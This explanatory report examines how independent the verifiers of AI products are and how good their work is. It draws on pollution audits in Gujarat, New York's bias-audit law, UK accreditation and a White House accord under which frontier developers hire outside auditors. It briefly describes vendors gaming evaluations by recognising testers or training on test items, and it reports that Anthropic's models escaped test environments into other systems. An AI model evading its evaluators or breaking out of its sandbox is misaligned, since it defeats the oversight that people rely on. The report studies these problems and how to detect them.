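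The vendor also helps decide what the verifier examines. The outside auditors of Pymetrics, a hiring software company, used a "cooperative audit", in which the company helped frame the questions. *Outsider Oversight* treats this as a compromise of the auditors' independence. The billing agent's vendor could similarly ask for a test in English only. The start-up might then do careful work and report an accurate result that doesn't cover Polish speakers.

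A vendor that controls which reports are published can mislead buyers even if every verifier is honest. Suppose the agent's true accuracy is 94%, and the vendor pays five start-ups to test it on 1,000 questions each. In each test, the agent has about a 10% chance of scoring 95% or more by luck, so there is a 41% chance that it will do so in at least one of them. The vendor can publish that report and keep the other four confidential.

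Selling other services to the same company may also compromise a verifier's independence. An accounting firm might earn £60,000 from examining the agent and £900,000 from advising the same vendor on tax. *Outsider Oversight* cites research suggesting that auditors who try to sell clients other services are more likely to produce favourable audits. The same problem arises under the EU's Digital Services Act, which makes the largest online platforms pay for yearly audits. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) asks whether PwC or EY would hesitate to publish a negative report on Meta's or Google's recommendation systems if the firm also audited that company's accounts, but it offers no case in which this happened.

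A verifier that refuses the developer's money can still face pressure. A researcher who tests AI models for free may need the developer's permission to test the next one, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this could discourage harsh findings. A verifier that has worked with a developer for six years knows where to look for problems, but its staff have probably also made friends there, which can make them less independent.

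### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks turned large numbers of mortgages into securities and paid agencies to rate how safe they were. The banks could choose among the agencies. Many securities with the highest rating lost much of their value when homeowners stopped paying.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest payments from rated companies affected credit ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams inside one rating agency. The team that monitored existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more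 business at stake.

A vendor shopping for a lenient tester is much like those banks, and the supplier is much like the investors, who couldn't easily redo the analysis. Financial regulation also used ratings, so some investors needed a high rating whether or not they believed it. Something similar happens when a contract requires an AI certificate and nobody reads the report behind it.

However, a credit rating is a forecast, and years may pass before anyone learns that it was wrong. If a start-up says that version 4.4 of the agent answers 96% of billing questions correctly, someone else can test the same version on another thousand questions next week. Claims about rare disasters are much more like credit ratings, because a bad judgement can go unnoticed until the disaster happens.

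In 2008, the credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for ratings upfront. A vendor that had to pay all five start-ups before seeing their scores could not pressure them by withholding payment, but it could still choose which report to publish.

### Volkswagen and the recognisable test

Volkswagen's fraud could fool even a strict tester. For years, the company sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned up the pollution controls during the test. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for a non-profit, found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board.

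An AI vendor could cheat in a similar way, for instance by recognising the tester's account and sending the tester's questions to a better model. It could also train the agent on the test questions. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies promise not to keep or train on an auditor's questions, and that auditors plant distinctive marked items among them. If a later model reproduces those items, the auditor has evidence that the company broke its promise.

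Volkswagen had to build its trick into the cars, whereas an AI product can differ from the tested one without any plan to deceive. Brundage and colleagues report that providers have swapped in weaker models at busy times without telling evaluators. But a tester can pose as an ordinary customer much more easily with a chat agent than with a car. If the tester sends 200 questions from its known account and 200 similar ones from ordinary accounts, and the agent gets 194 right for the known account but 176 for the others, chance is a very unlikely explanation and the vendor has to account for the difference.

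A skilled verifier that depends on the client may keep quiet about what it finds. Changing who pays addresses that problem, but even an independent verifier can be fooled if its test is predictable.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether changing how auditors are paid makes them more honest comes from a study of factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit by an outside auditor. Each factory in the study chose and paid a private firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the factory's air and water emissions, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

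The system had formal safeguards. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

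The researchers took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a few weeks. The researchers called these visits "backchecks".
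- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to some plants still audited under the old rules, so the researchers could compare reported with actual pollution in both groups. Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported plants as meeting a pollution limit in 29% of cases. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Under the new rules, these false reports fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

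Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firms reported more truthfully when the plant hadn't chosen them. This is perhaps the most useful finding for AI assurance, because it means the improvement didn't depend on replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, so these plants had the most to lose.

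### What carries over to AI

A vendor that hires its own AI tester can shop for a good result, just as a plant that hires its own pollution auditor can. Gujarat also shows that qualifications, a limit on tenure and the threat of losing a licence may not be enough to prevent this. Buyers of AI assurance could borrow the price check. If a start-up offers to test an agent for less than its experts' time would cost, the vendor should ask what work will be left out.

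Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed, though they have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Higher pay without backchecks could make cheating more profitable. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would attract customers even with backchecks. A government that adopted only the central fund for AI audits couldn't assume it would get the same results.

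Backchecks may be easier with AI than with factory smoke, because the vendor can store a copy of version 4.4 for a second start-up to test, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. The second score still won't match the first perfectly. If the true accuracy is 95% and both start-ups ask 1,000 randomly chosen questions, their scores will usually be within two points of each other, so a gap of five points would need an explanation. Red teaming is harder to backcheck, because a second team may find a new way to extract customers' data through luck or inventiveness, even if the first team did nothing wrong.

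Random assignment works only if all the verifiers can do the job. Gujarat's auditors measured the same pollutants with the same methods, but AI verifiers often specialise. A firm drawn at random from a list that includes bias auditors and password experts might not be able to test claim (b), that the agent never leaks customers' data, so somebody would first have to decide which firms were qualified.

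The effect on pollution also depended on a regulator that could close a plant or cut off its electricity. No such regulator sets a minimum accuracy for billing agents. A truthful report of 80% accuracy would harm the vendor only if buyers saw it and chose another vendor.

### New York City's compulsory bias audits

New York City makes private audits of some AI tools compulsory but leaves employers to hire the auditors. The city passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*. Employers and employment agencies that use certain automated tools to screen job candidates or choose staff for promotion must have the tools audited every year by an independent auditor. The companies that build the tools have no such duty, although the auditor often needs their data.

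A tool counts only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the tool's score and an interview equal weight could decide that the law doesn't apply. Another employer using the same tool on the same kind of candidate might need an audit.

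The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. The law doesn't cover bias by age or disability, and it doesn't set a minimum ratio. This law lets an employer keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5 if the employer publishes the figure.

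The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The notice must tell candidates how to request an alternative process, but the employer does not have to provide one unless another law requires it. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023. They searched as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices, of which 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers with open jobs in the city.

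The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used a tool at all, and others may have used one and decided that the law didn't cover it. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell whether the rest are breaking the law.

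Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the usual warning sign. But auditors interviewed for a companion paper, *Auditing Work* (2024), said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the results. That could be a rational choice. Even at $1,500 a day, a year's fines for one violation come to $547,500, and a published ratio of 0.6 might be evidence in a discrimination case that costs more.

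Quite a few companies published unfavourable results, which makes it harder to believe that employers hid them all. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered a later and larger collection of 116 audits, all they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier figure, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and is counted if even one is low.

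The larger problem in this collection was missing data. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selected 50% of men and 45 of the 100 applicants known to be women. The impact ratio is 0.45/0.50, or 0.9. Now suppose another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, its selection rate for women would be 45/150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If it selected them all, the ratio would be about 1.27.

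Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the published audits that gave enough information. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

Some audits had little to do with real applicants. The law allows "test data" when an employer doesn't have enough records of its own, and 16% of the audit reports used it. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. An auditor who does this can find a tool fair without measuring what it does. Other audits pooled data from many employers, so readers often couldn't tell how much came from the company that posted the report.

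### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

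The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mainly waited for complaints, which often didn't reach it. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, operators misrouted 75% of the calls. The department had reviewed the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

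According to DLA Piper, the department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since ordered a study of how such tools affect employees. Illinois regulates AI in employment decisions more directly, and since January 2026 its human rights law has required notices about this use and banned discriminatory uses (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

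### Which of these failures concern independence?

The interviews for *Auditing Work* give some reason to blame the poor results on auditors' dependence on their clients. The law bars auditors from having a financial stake in the outcome but leaves much else open. Many of the auditors worked for companies they already knew, and some also sold those clients advice. Some employers had a different department do the audit and called that independent. One auditor said that anyone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", though this auditor and others said they would never do so.

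But most of the failures would have occurred even with perfectly independent auditors.

| What went wrong | Kind of failure | What might fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Employers decide whether the law covers their tool | Scope | A definition based on what the tool does |
| The law sets no minimum ratio | Scope | A threshold, or a duty to justify low ratios |
| The city waited for complaints and missed problems | Enforcement | Inspections and trained reviewers |
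| Auditors lacked data or used invented data | Measurement | Rules on missing data and on test data |
| Employers can keep an audit off their websites | Client control of publication | Auditors file every report with the city |
| Auditors advise their clients or work for them | Independence | A stricter definition, or assigned auditors |

An honest auditor can't examine a tool that an employer never mentions. The Gujarat experiment had the same limitation. Assigning auditors made the reports more truthful, but around 30% of the plants submitted no audit in a given year, and the new rules made no significant difference to this.

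Local Law 144 is therefore weak evidence that paid AI auditors skew their results in clients' favour, but better evidence that requiring companies to hire an auditor achieves little if they decide whether the requirement applies to them and nobody checks. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public collection of audits, which would solve part of the problem cheaply. If auditors had to file their reports there, clients could no longer withhold them.

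### KPMG's certificate for its own agent

In the New York cases, one company usually hires another to examine its tool, but some companies in the AI assurance market are each other's customers, examiners and possible business partners. On 27 August 2026, KPMG's US firm and AIUC announced that aIQ Capture, a KPMG product that uses AI agents, had earned a certificate under AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1. The product had undergone more than 900 technical tests, including attempts to manipulate it and to make it give false answers.

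The same announcement said KPMG would join the AIUC-1 Consortium, a group of more than 250 corporate security leaders who help shape the standard. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani spoke of "opening the door to a broader assurance relationship" between the companies. Neither company has said what that relationship might involve.

The announcement gives no reason to think that AIUC was lenient. But it doesn't report how many of the 900 tests the product failed at first, who the auditor was or who paid, so readers have little basis for judging the claim of "independent validation".

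The overlap could matter more in future than it did in August. If KPMG started recommending AIUC-1 to clients or auditing them against it, AIUC would be testing an important business partner's product four times a year, and a failed test would embarrass both companies. KPMG would also be helping to shape a standard that its own product has to meet and that it is paid to apply to others.

Standards bodies often include the companies that must follow their standards, because those companies know what is practical. An electrical firm isn't suspect just because it sits on a wiring committee. AIUC's position raises doubt because it both writes the standard and tests the products. A separate auditor decides whether a product meets the standard, but auditors need AIUC's accreditation, so they may hesitate to object if a commercial relationship starts to affect the results. The companies could reduce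 that doubt by disclosing any payments between them and letting an unconnected tester repeat some of the 900 tests.

### The firms' safeguards and their gaps

Verifiers have rules against the more obvious conflicts of interest, such as the ban on accountants examining their own work. Under these rules, a firm that designed the billing agent's approval process could not later verify it. The rules still allow a firm to verify the work of a vendor that it hopes will hire it again.

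Some professions also limit how much of a firm's income may come from one client. Brundage and colleagues cite common thresholds of 10% and 15%. For a start-up with yearly income of £400,000, a £60,000 contract would reach the higher threshold. The same contract is trivial for an accounting firm with income of £2 billion, but it may be a large part of the business of the partner who signs the report. A limit on the whole firm's income from a client doesn't address that partner's dependence on the contract.

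Other safeguards address conflicts of interest among individual staff. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for staff who move between a developer and its auditor, and would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they examine. They admit that many experts on the most advanced AI hold such shares, and that excluding them all could leave too few auditors. As a compromise, they would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction. This seems reasonable, provided the lead auditor understands the work well enough to disagree with them.

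Disclosing possible conflicts of interest is easy, and AEF-1, a standard from a group of AI evaluation organisations, requires evaluators to do it. The standard also bars payment that depends on the result. However, disclosure doesn't remove the conflict. Someone relying on a score might learn that the start-up that produced it earns 40% of its income from the vendor it evaluated, and still have no way to work out how many points to take off.

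A bigger change would be to have someone other than the company pay the verifier, though every payer, including an insurer, has its own interests. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, companies that use AI, regulator-run funds and industry levies as possible sources of money. They don't recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well each would work, but they think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention. They wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. The paper lists two of its many contributors as working for AIUC, which sells certification tied to insurance.

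The electricity supplier could copy much of the Gujarat scheme in its contract with the vendor. The two companies would agree on three qualified start-ups and draw one by lot. The vendor would pay a fixed £60,000 to a solicitor before the test, and the start-up would send its full report to both companies at the same time. There would be a 20% chance of a second start-up repeating the test on a stored copy of the same version. If a repeat cost £30,000, this would add an average of £6,000 to the price. A vendor with many other customers might refuse these terms, so a small supplier would probably have to join with others to get them.

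## Who checks the verifiers?

Before the supplier and the vendor can draw one of three qualified start-ups by lot, somebody has to decide which start-ups qualify. The supplier wants outside help because it doesn't know how to test an AI agent, so it is badly placed to make that decision. Other industries rely on a chain of recognition, in which each organisation checks the one below it. The best-developed chain for AI is the one behind ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems.

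### The chain behind a 42001 certificate

A management system is the set of policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run something, in this case its work on AI. According to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*, ISO/IEC 42001 covers leadership, risk management, operational controls, performance evaluation and continual improvement. If the billing agent's vendor applied for a certificate, an auditor from a certification company would interview managers, read risk assessments and check whether staff follow the vendor's written routines. For example, if the vendor's policy requires a senior manager to review complaints about the agent every month, the auditor might ask for the minutes of the last three reviews.

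Anyone who certifies management systems, whether for AI or workplace safety, must meet ISO/IEC 17021-1, which requires competence, impartiality and consistency. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for certifiers of AI management systems, including technical competence. Without it, an auditor who has spent ten years inspecting factories may be skilled at reviewing meeting minutes but not know that a language model rented by a vendor can change without the vendor doing anything.

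A national accreditation body then checks the certifier. In the UK this is UKAS, and in the United States it is usually the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB). The accreditation body's assessors examine the certifier's procedures and staff, and watch its auditors at work. In September 2025, UKAS was carrying out these "witnessed assessments" in Britain, the United States, China and India. Accreditation bodies in different countries assess one another under international agreements, so there is no final authority above them.

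| Who is under examination | Who examines it | Main question | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor | A certifier | Does it manage its work on AI properly? | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| The certifier | UKAS or ANAB | Is it competent, impartial and consistent? | ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 42006 |
| UKAS or ANAB | Accreditation bodies from other countries | Does it assess certifiers properly? | ISO/IEC 17011 |

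Nobody in this chain has to test the agent on even one billing question. The vendor sets its own objectives, so it could aim for 80% correct answers, measure 81% every month, discuss the result and keep its certificate. The standard allows this because it has to suit a hospital, a bank and a maker of billing agents, and no single error rate would be right for all of them.

A supplier that wants to know an AI system's accuracy still needs a test, and certifiers have started to sell services that assess products more directly. In October 2026, BSI launched schemes for high-risk biometrics, language model performance and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). Accreditation applies only to named activities, so BSI's accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 isn't evidence that it measures language model performance well.

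The chain is also new. BSI (2025) announced on 17 November 2025 that it was the first certifier to receive UKAS accreditation for this work, and BSI (2026) announced its accreditation by ANAB the following March. UKAS's first group of applicants had seven certifiers, including Schellman, and another 12 were applying after them. LRQA has since gained UKAS accreditation, and so has ISOQAR, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026). UKAS has now finished its pilot, and its ordinary operations team handles applications.

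Buyers can easily confuse accreditation with certification. UKAS's chief executive, Matt Gantley, described BSI's achievement in a UKAS news item as "accreditation to ISO/IEC 42001". Strictly speaking, UKAS accredited BSI to ISO/IEC 17021-1, which allows BSI to issue accredited certificates against 42001. A vendor that advertises itself as "42001 accredited" probably has an ordinary certificate, which doesn't mean anyone has judged it competent to assess other companies.

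The supplier should also look up the certifier on UKAS's website, because a company can sell ISO 42001 certificates without accreditation. AIUC-1 has no such outside list, since AIUC authorises the auditors for its own standard.

### How good are the verifiers?

The UK government wrote in its 2025 roadmap that the quality of AI assurance on the market was "currently unclear". The evidence supports that assessment but does not show that the quality is poor.

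*Risky Analysis*, a World Privacy Forum report, estimates that up to 38% of AI governance tools contain a doubtful metric. The figure doesn't measure how often the tools caused harm. It isn't a failure rate for verifiers either, because companies also use such tools on their own systems, and a careful verifier might ignore the bad metric. The government cites this estimate without giving the number of tools or explaining how the forum chose them, so its readers can't tell whether the figure would hold for the tools now on sale.

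Groves and colleagues, of the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, interviewed 15 people who had audited or evaluated AI systems, worked on technical standards, or trained and certified others. The interviewees broadly agreed that assurance should check claims about AI systems and the organisations behind them. They also agreed that the work takes technical and legal knowledge and experience of managing risk.

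But the interviewees disagreed about what an assurance professional does. Their answers covered so many methods and disciplines that the researchers found no coherent set of activities they could call AI assurance. Interviewees also disagreed about the word "audit". Several from fields such as finance wanted to keep it for work with precise standards and known consequences, while others found it useful with clients. A supplier that asked three firms for "an AI audit" might therefore receive quotes for three different jobs, and the cheapest quote could cover the least work.

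Fifteen interviews can't show how often verifiers do bad work. The interviewees also stand to gain from a recognised profession, which is a reason to discount their confidence that one would help. Their disagreement about the basics is easier to believe because it doesn't make their field look good.

Training is another weak point. The government and the Alan Turing Institute found that assurance firms train AI auditors in-house because relevant courses are expensive and have little practical use. If each firm teaches its own version of the job, a buyer can't infer much from the title "AI auditor".

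None of this measures how often verifiers reach the wrong conclusion. New York's bias audits come closer because outsiders could examine the published summaries, whereas most assurance reports on AI are confidential.

### People, processes or firms

The government considered three ways to raise the quality of verifiers. It treated the certification of AI products as a separate question.

| Route | What a start-up testing the billing agent could show | Main attraction | Main difficulty |
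|---|---|---|---|
| Certify or register people | Its testers hold a recognised qualification or appear on a register | Buyers can see that staff have the right skills | Few suitable courses, and no agreed list of skills |
| Certify processes | Its bias audit follows a certified procedure | Different firms do the same job in the same way | Slow, expensive and hard to fit to custom work |
| Accredit firms | UKAS has judged it competent and impartial | A familiar mark that other countries accept | Few standards to accredit firms against |

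Certifying people and registering them are slightly different. People usually earn a certificate by learning a subject and passing an assessment. To join a register, they show that their existing skills and experience meet a professional standard. In regulated professions such as dentistry and law, meeting the standard is compulsory.

The government cites the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, to show the trouble with certifying processes. A 2021 survey found that approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost. Suppose that in January a start-up invents a better way to attack AI agents. If approval took nine months, the start-up would have to choose until October between its new, uncertified method and a certified one it knows is worse. Start-ups also combine methods differently for each client,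 so a certificate for one method might cover only a third of the job.

Accrediting firms is difficult because one set of requirements would have to cover both a company that calculates refund ratios and one that tests whether it can steal customer records. The government concluded that accredited certification of a firm's management system was the most feasible option for now. But this would repeat the limitation of ISO/IEC 42001 for the verifiers themselves, because a start-up could be well managed and still miss a serious leak.

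### The choice to begin with people

The government began with people, partly because it thought the market too immature to benefit fully from the other two routes. It hoped that recognised qualifications would make customers more confident in assurance firms and give newcomers a way into the job. The UK Cyber Security Council was a precedent, as it sets a standard of competence for the cyber security profession and recognises specialisms within it. AI auditing would probably come first, since it is more mature than other kinds of AI assurance.

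Another argument for this route is that skills last longer than procedures, which stay the same until a committee changes them. A good tester who learned to attack chatbots in 2024 can learn to attack agents that make payments.

The Gujarat experiment gives strong reason for doubt. The pollution auditors there were qualified and certified, but they often misreported when the factories chose and paid them. A registered AI tester whose employer wants to keep the vendor's business would be in much the same position. Registration might help a little, because a tester could refuse to soften a report by saying they would be struck off for it. This defence works only if somebody hears complaints and does strike people off.

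Practitioners interviewed by Groves and colleagues thought it unlikely that any one person would have deep expertise in technology, law and risk management, and preferred teams of specialists. But a register lists individuals, so a start-up with 40 staff could advertise its three registered auditors and send none of them to test the billing agent. The supplier should therefore ask for the names and qualifications of the people who will do the work.

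Groves and colleagues recommend certificates with separate "tracks", so that a buyer could see, for example, that someone is qualified in bias testing but not in security. Their interviewees disagreed about who should issue the certificates, and warned that certification might not standardise practice enough to improve it.

One such certificate already has official backing. PECB (2026), a certification company, says that on 18 August it became the first body UKAS accredited to certify people who implement and audit AI systems under ISO/IEC 42001. This is progress, because in 2025 the government complained that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued certificates in AI assurance skills. But the scheme is built around a management standard. Someone who passes should be able to judge the minutes of the vendor's complaints reviews, but testing whether the agent can be tricked into revealing a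 neighbour's bill takes a different skill.

### What the UK has delivered since 2025

In June 2026, DSIT launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, with a first term of one year, to lay the foundations of the new profession. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* names BCS, the professional body for computing, as the consortium's leader. The other founding members are UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts.

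The trade association techUK leads a separate industry advisory group, as it explains in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). techUK expects NPL, the UK's national measurement institute, to handle measurement and innovation together with the AI Security Institute.

For its first year, the consortium has promised a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics, requirements for the information that verifiers need, and recommendations on data standards and the future of the profession. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* adds that people will probably show that they follow the code through a professional register.

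In *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, ICAEW welcomes the government's attention to independence, competence and ethics, which the accountants' code also covers. ICAEW can discipline members who break that code. A voluntary register could remove an AI auditor's name, but the auditor could carry on selling audits.

Several members stand to gain from the plan. BCS called for registering AI assurance professionals before the government chose to do so, and says its recommendations feature throughout the roadmap. A larger market would also bring work to BSI, which sells certification, and to UKAS, which accredits certifiers. These organisations would be hard to leave out, since they know how to run registers and accreditation schemes. But the plan is supposed to help the companies that buy AI assurance, and no founding member mainly represents them.

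The funding is harder to trace. The roadmap promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to test highly capable AI systems, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. In January, DSIT signed a contract with NPL to run a Centre for AI Measurement. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), the official contract notice, values the contract at £10.5 million before VAT, for four years from April 2026. DSIT awarded the contract without competition.

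NPL called the centre a "cornerstone" of the fund, and ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means* describes it as part of the fund. If the contract's £10.5 million comes from the fund's £11 million, only £500,000 is left for everyone else. But the budgets may be separate. The contract notice doesn't mention the fund, and the AI minister listed the centre and the fund as separate steps in a written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

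There is little sign of grants to start-ups. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), last updated on 28 July, lists the fund as active but names no awards. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, the programme for an event on 10 November, still refers to "future funding and support opportunities".

The centre was also still choosing its priorities in the autumn. It asked the public for evidence on which testing problems to tackle first, with a deadline of 9 October (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*). Its contract requires at least three research outputs a year, but it could meet that target without making any verifier more accurate.

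| Promise | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Consortium | Delivered in June 2026 |
| Code of ethics, skills framework and information requirements | Announced, and due by about June 2027 |
| Certification or registration of AI assurance professionals | Under discussion |
| Centre for AI Measurement | Contract signed, with research at an early stage |
| Innovation fund's open round for applicants | Announced for spring 2026, with no awards named by late July |
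| UKAS accreditation of 42001 certifiers | Delivered, with several certifiers accredited |

Accreditation, the one finished scheme in this table, was UKAS's own project and began before the roadmap. Penketh reports in *All change in government departments for the tech sector* that the government decided, in a reshuffle under a new prime minister, to abolish DSIT, which convened the consortium, and share out its functions. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, will now attend cabinet, so the work may keep its political support, but another department will have to take over the timetable.

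### Standards too early or too late

Some people in the field would welcome a delay in standards because they worry that an early standard would fix today's methods in place before anyone knows whether they work. Groves and colleagues found that some practitioners wanted standards because they make clear what a verifier should cover, while others had seen standards narrow the work and its results. For example, if a standard were written for chatbots that only answer questions, a verifier who followed it and noticed that a billing agent could overpay refunds might have no place in the report for that finding.

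An early standard can also be hard to replace with a better one, because firms that have already paid for certificates under it have a reason to resist the change.

But buyers are choosing verifiers now, and without a standard they can't tell good work from bad. In its press release *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001*, BSI warns of a possible "wild west" of unchecked audit providers. BSI has a commercial interest in saying this because it sells accredited certification, but the interviewees' disagreement about the word "audit" suggests that the worry is reasonable. Waiting also lets careless firms build up clients and reputations.

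The case for an early standard on reporting seems much stronger than the case for an early standard on methods. A standard that required every verifier to use the same 1,000 billing questions would go out of date quickly, and vendors would soon train their agents on the questions. A reporting standard could require every report to state the version tested, the number of questions, who chose them, who marked the answers and the margin of error. Verifiers would still be free to improve their methods, and the supplier could see that one firm had asked 1,000 questions and another had asked 50.

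A full report can still describe incompetent work. Medical laboratories deal with this problem through proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends every laboratory the same sample, whose contents it already knows, and compares their answers. NPL's contract includes helping industry to validate new assurance services, so its centre could try something similar. It might build a billing agent with 20 hidden faults and give several verifiers a week to find them. If one firm found 17 and another found 9, luck would be an unlikely explanation, and buyers would see a difference in skill that certificates don't show. The organiser would have to plant new faults each time, because the firms would soon learn the old ones.

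## What will outside auditors of the most advanced AI models be able to confirm?

The vendor of the billing agent probably rents its language model from a large AI developer. Six large AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, so the electricity supplier may soon hear that the model's developer has had an independent audit. How much that should reassure the supplier depends on what the auditors check and how much the developer lets them see.

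### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

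The accord is only a page or two long. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its main commitments. Companies that train and deploy frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones, promise "four layers of controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking into other systems
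- an internal team that makes sure these controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- "an independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended"
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them

The words about hacking refer to recent events. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

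The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new legal duties. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

### A deadline for hiring but not for reporting

The September text had no dates, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out those dates.

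| What each company agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up the internal team | 31 December 2026 |
| Hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce how and when it will introduce its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Convene the board committee to check compliance (an aim) | 31 January 2027 |

The White House announced only that the companies "will aim to" hold the board meeting, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The story doesn't name an auditor or say what kind of organisation the companies had in mind. The accord allows an "auditor or evaluator", so one company could choose an accounting firm, another a testing start-up and a third a non-profit research group, and their reports would have little in common.

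The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies must also hire them a month before the standards have to be in place. An auditor that starts early could usefully point out gaps in the draft standards, but if it writes large parts of them, it will later be judging its own work.

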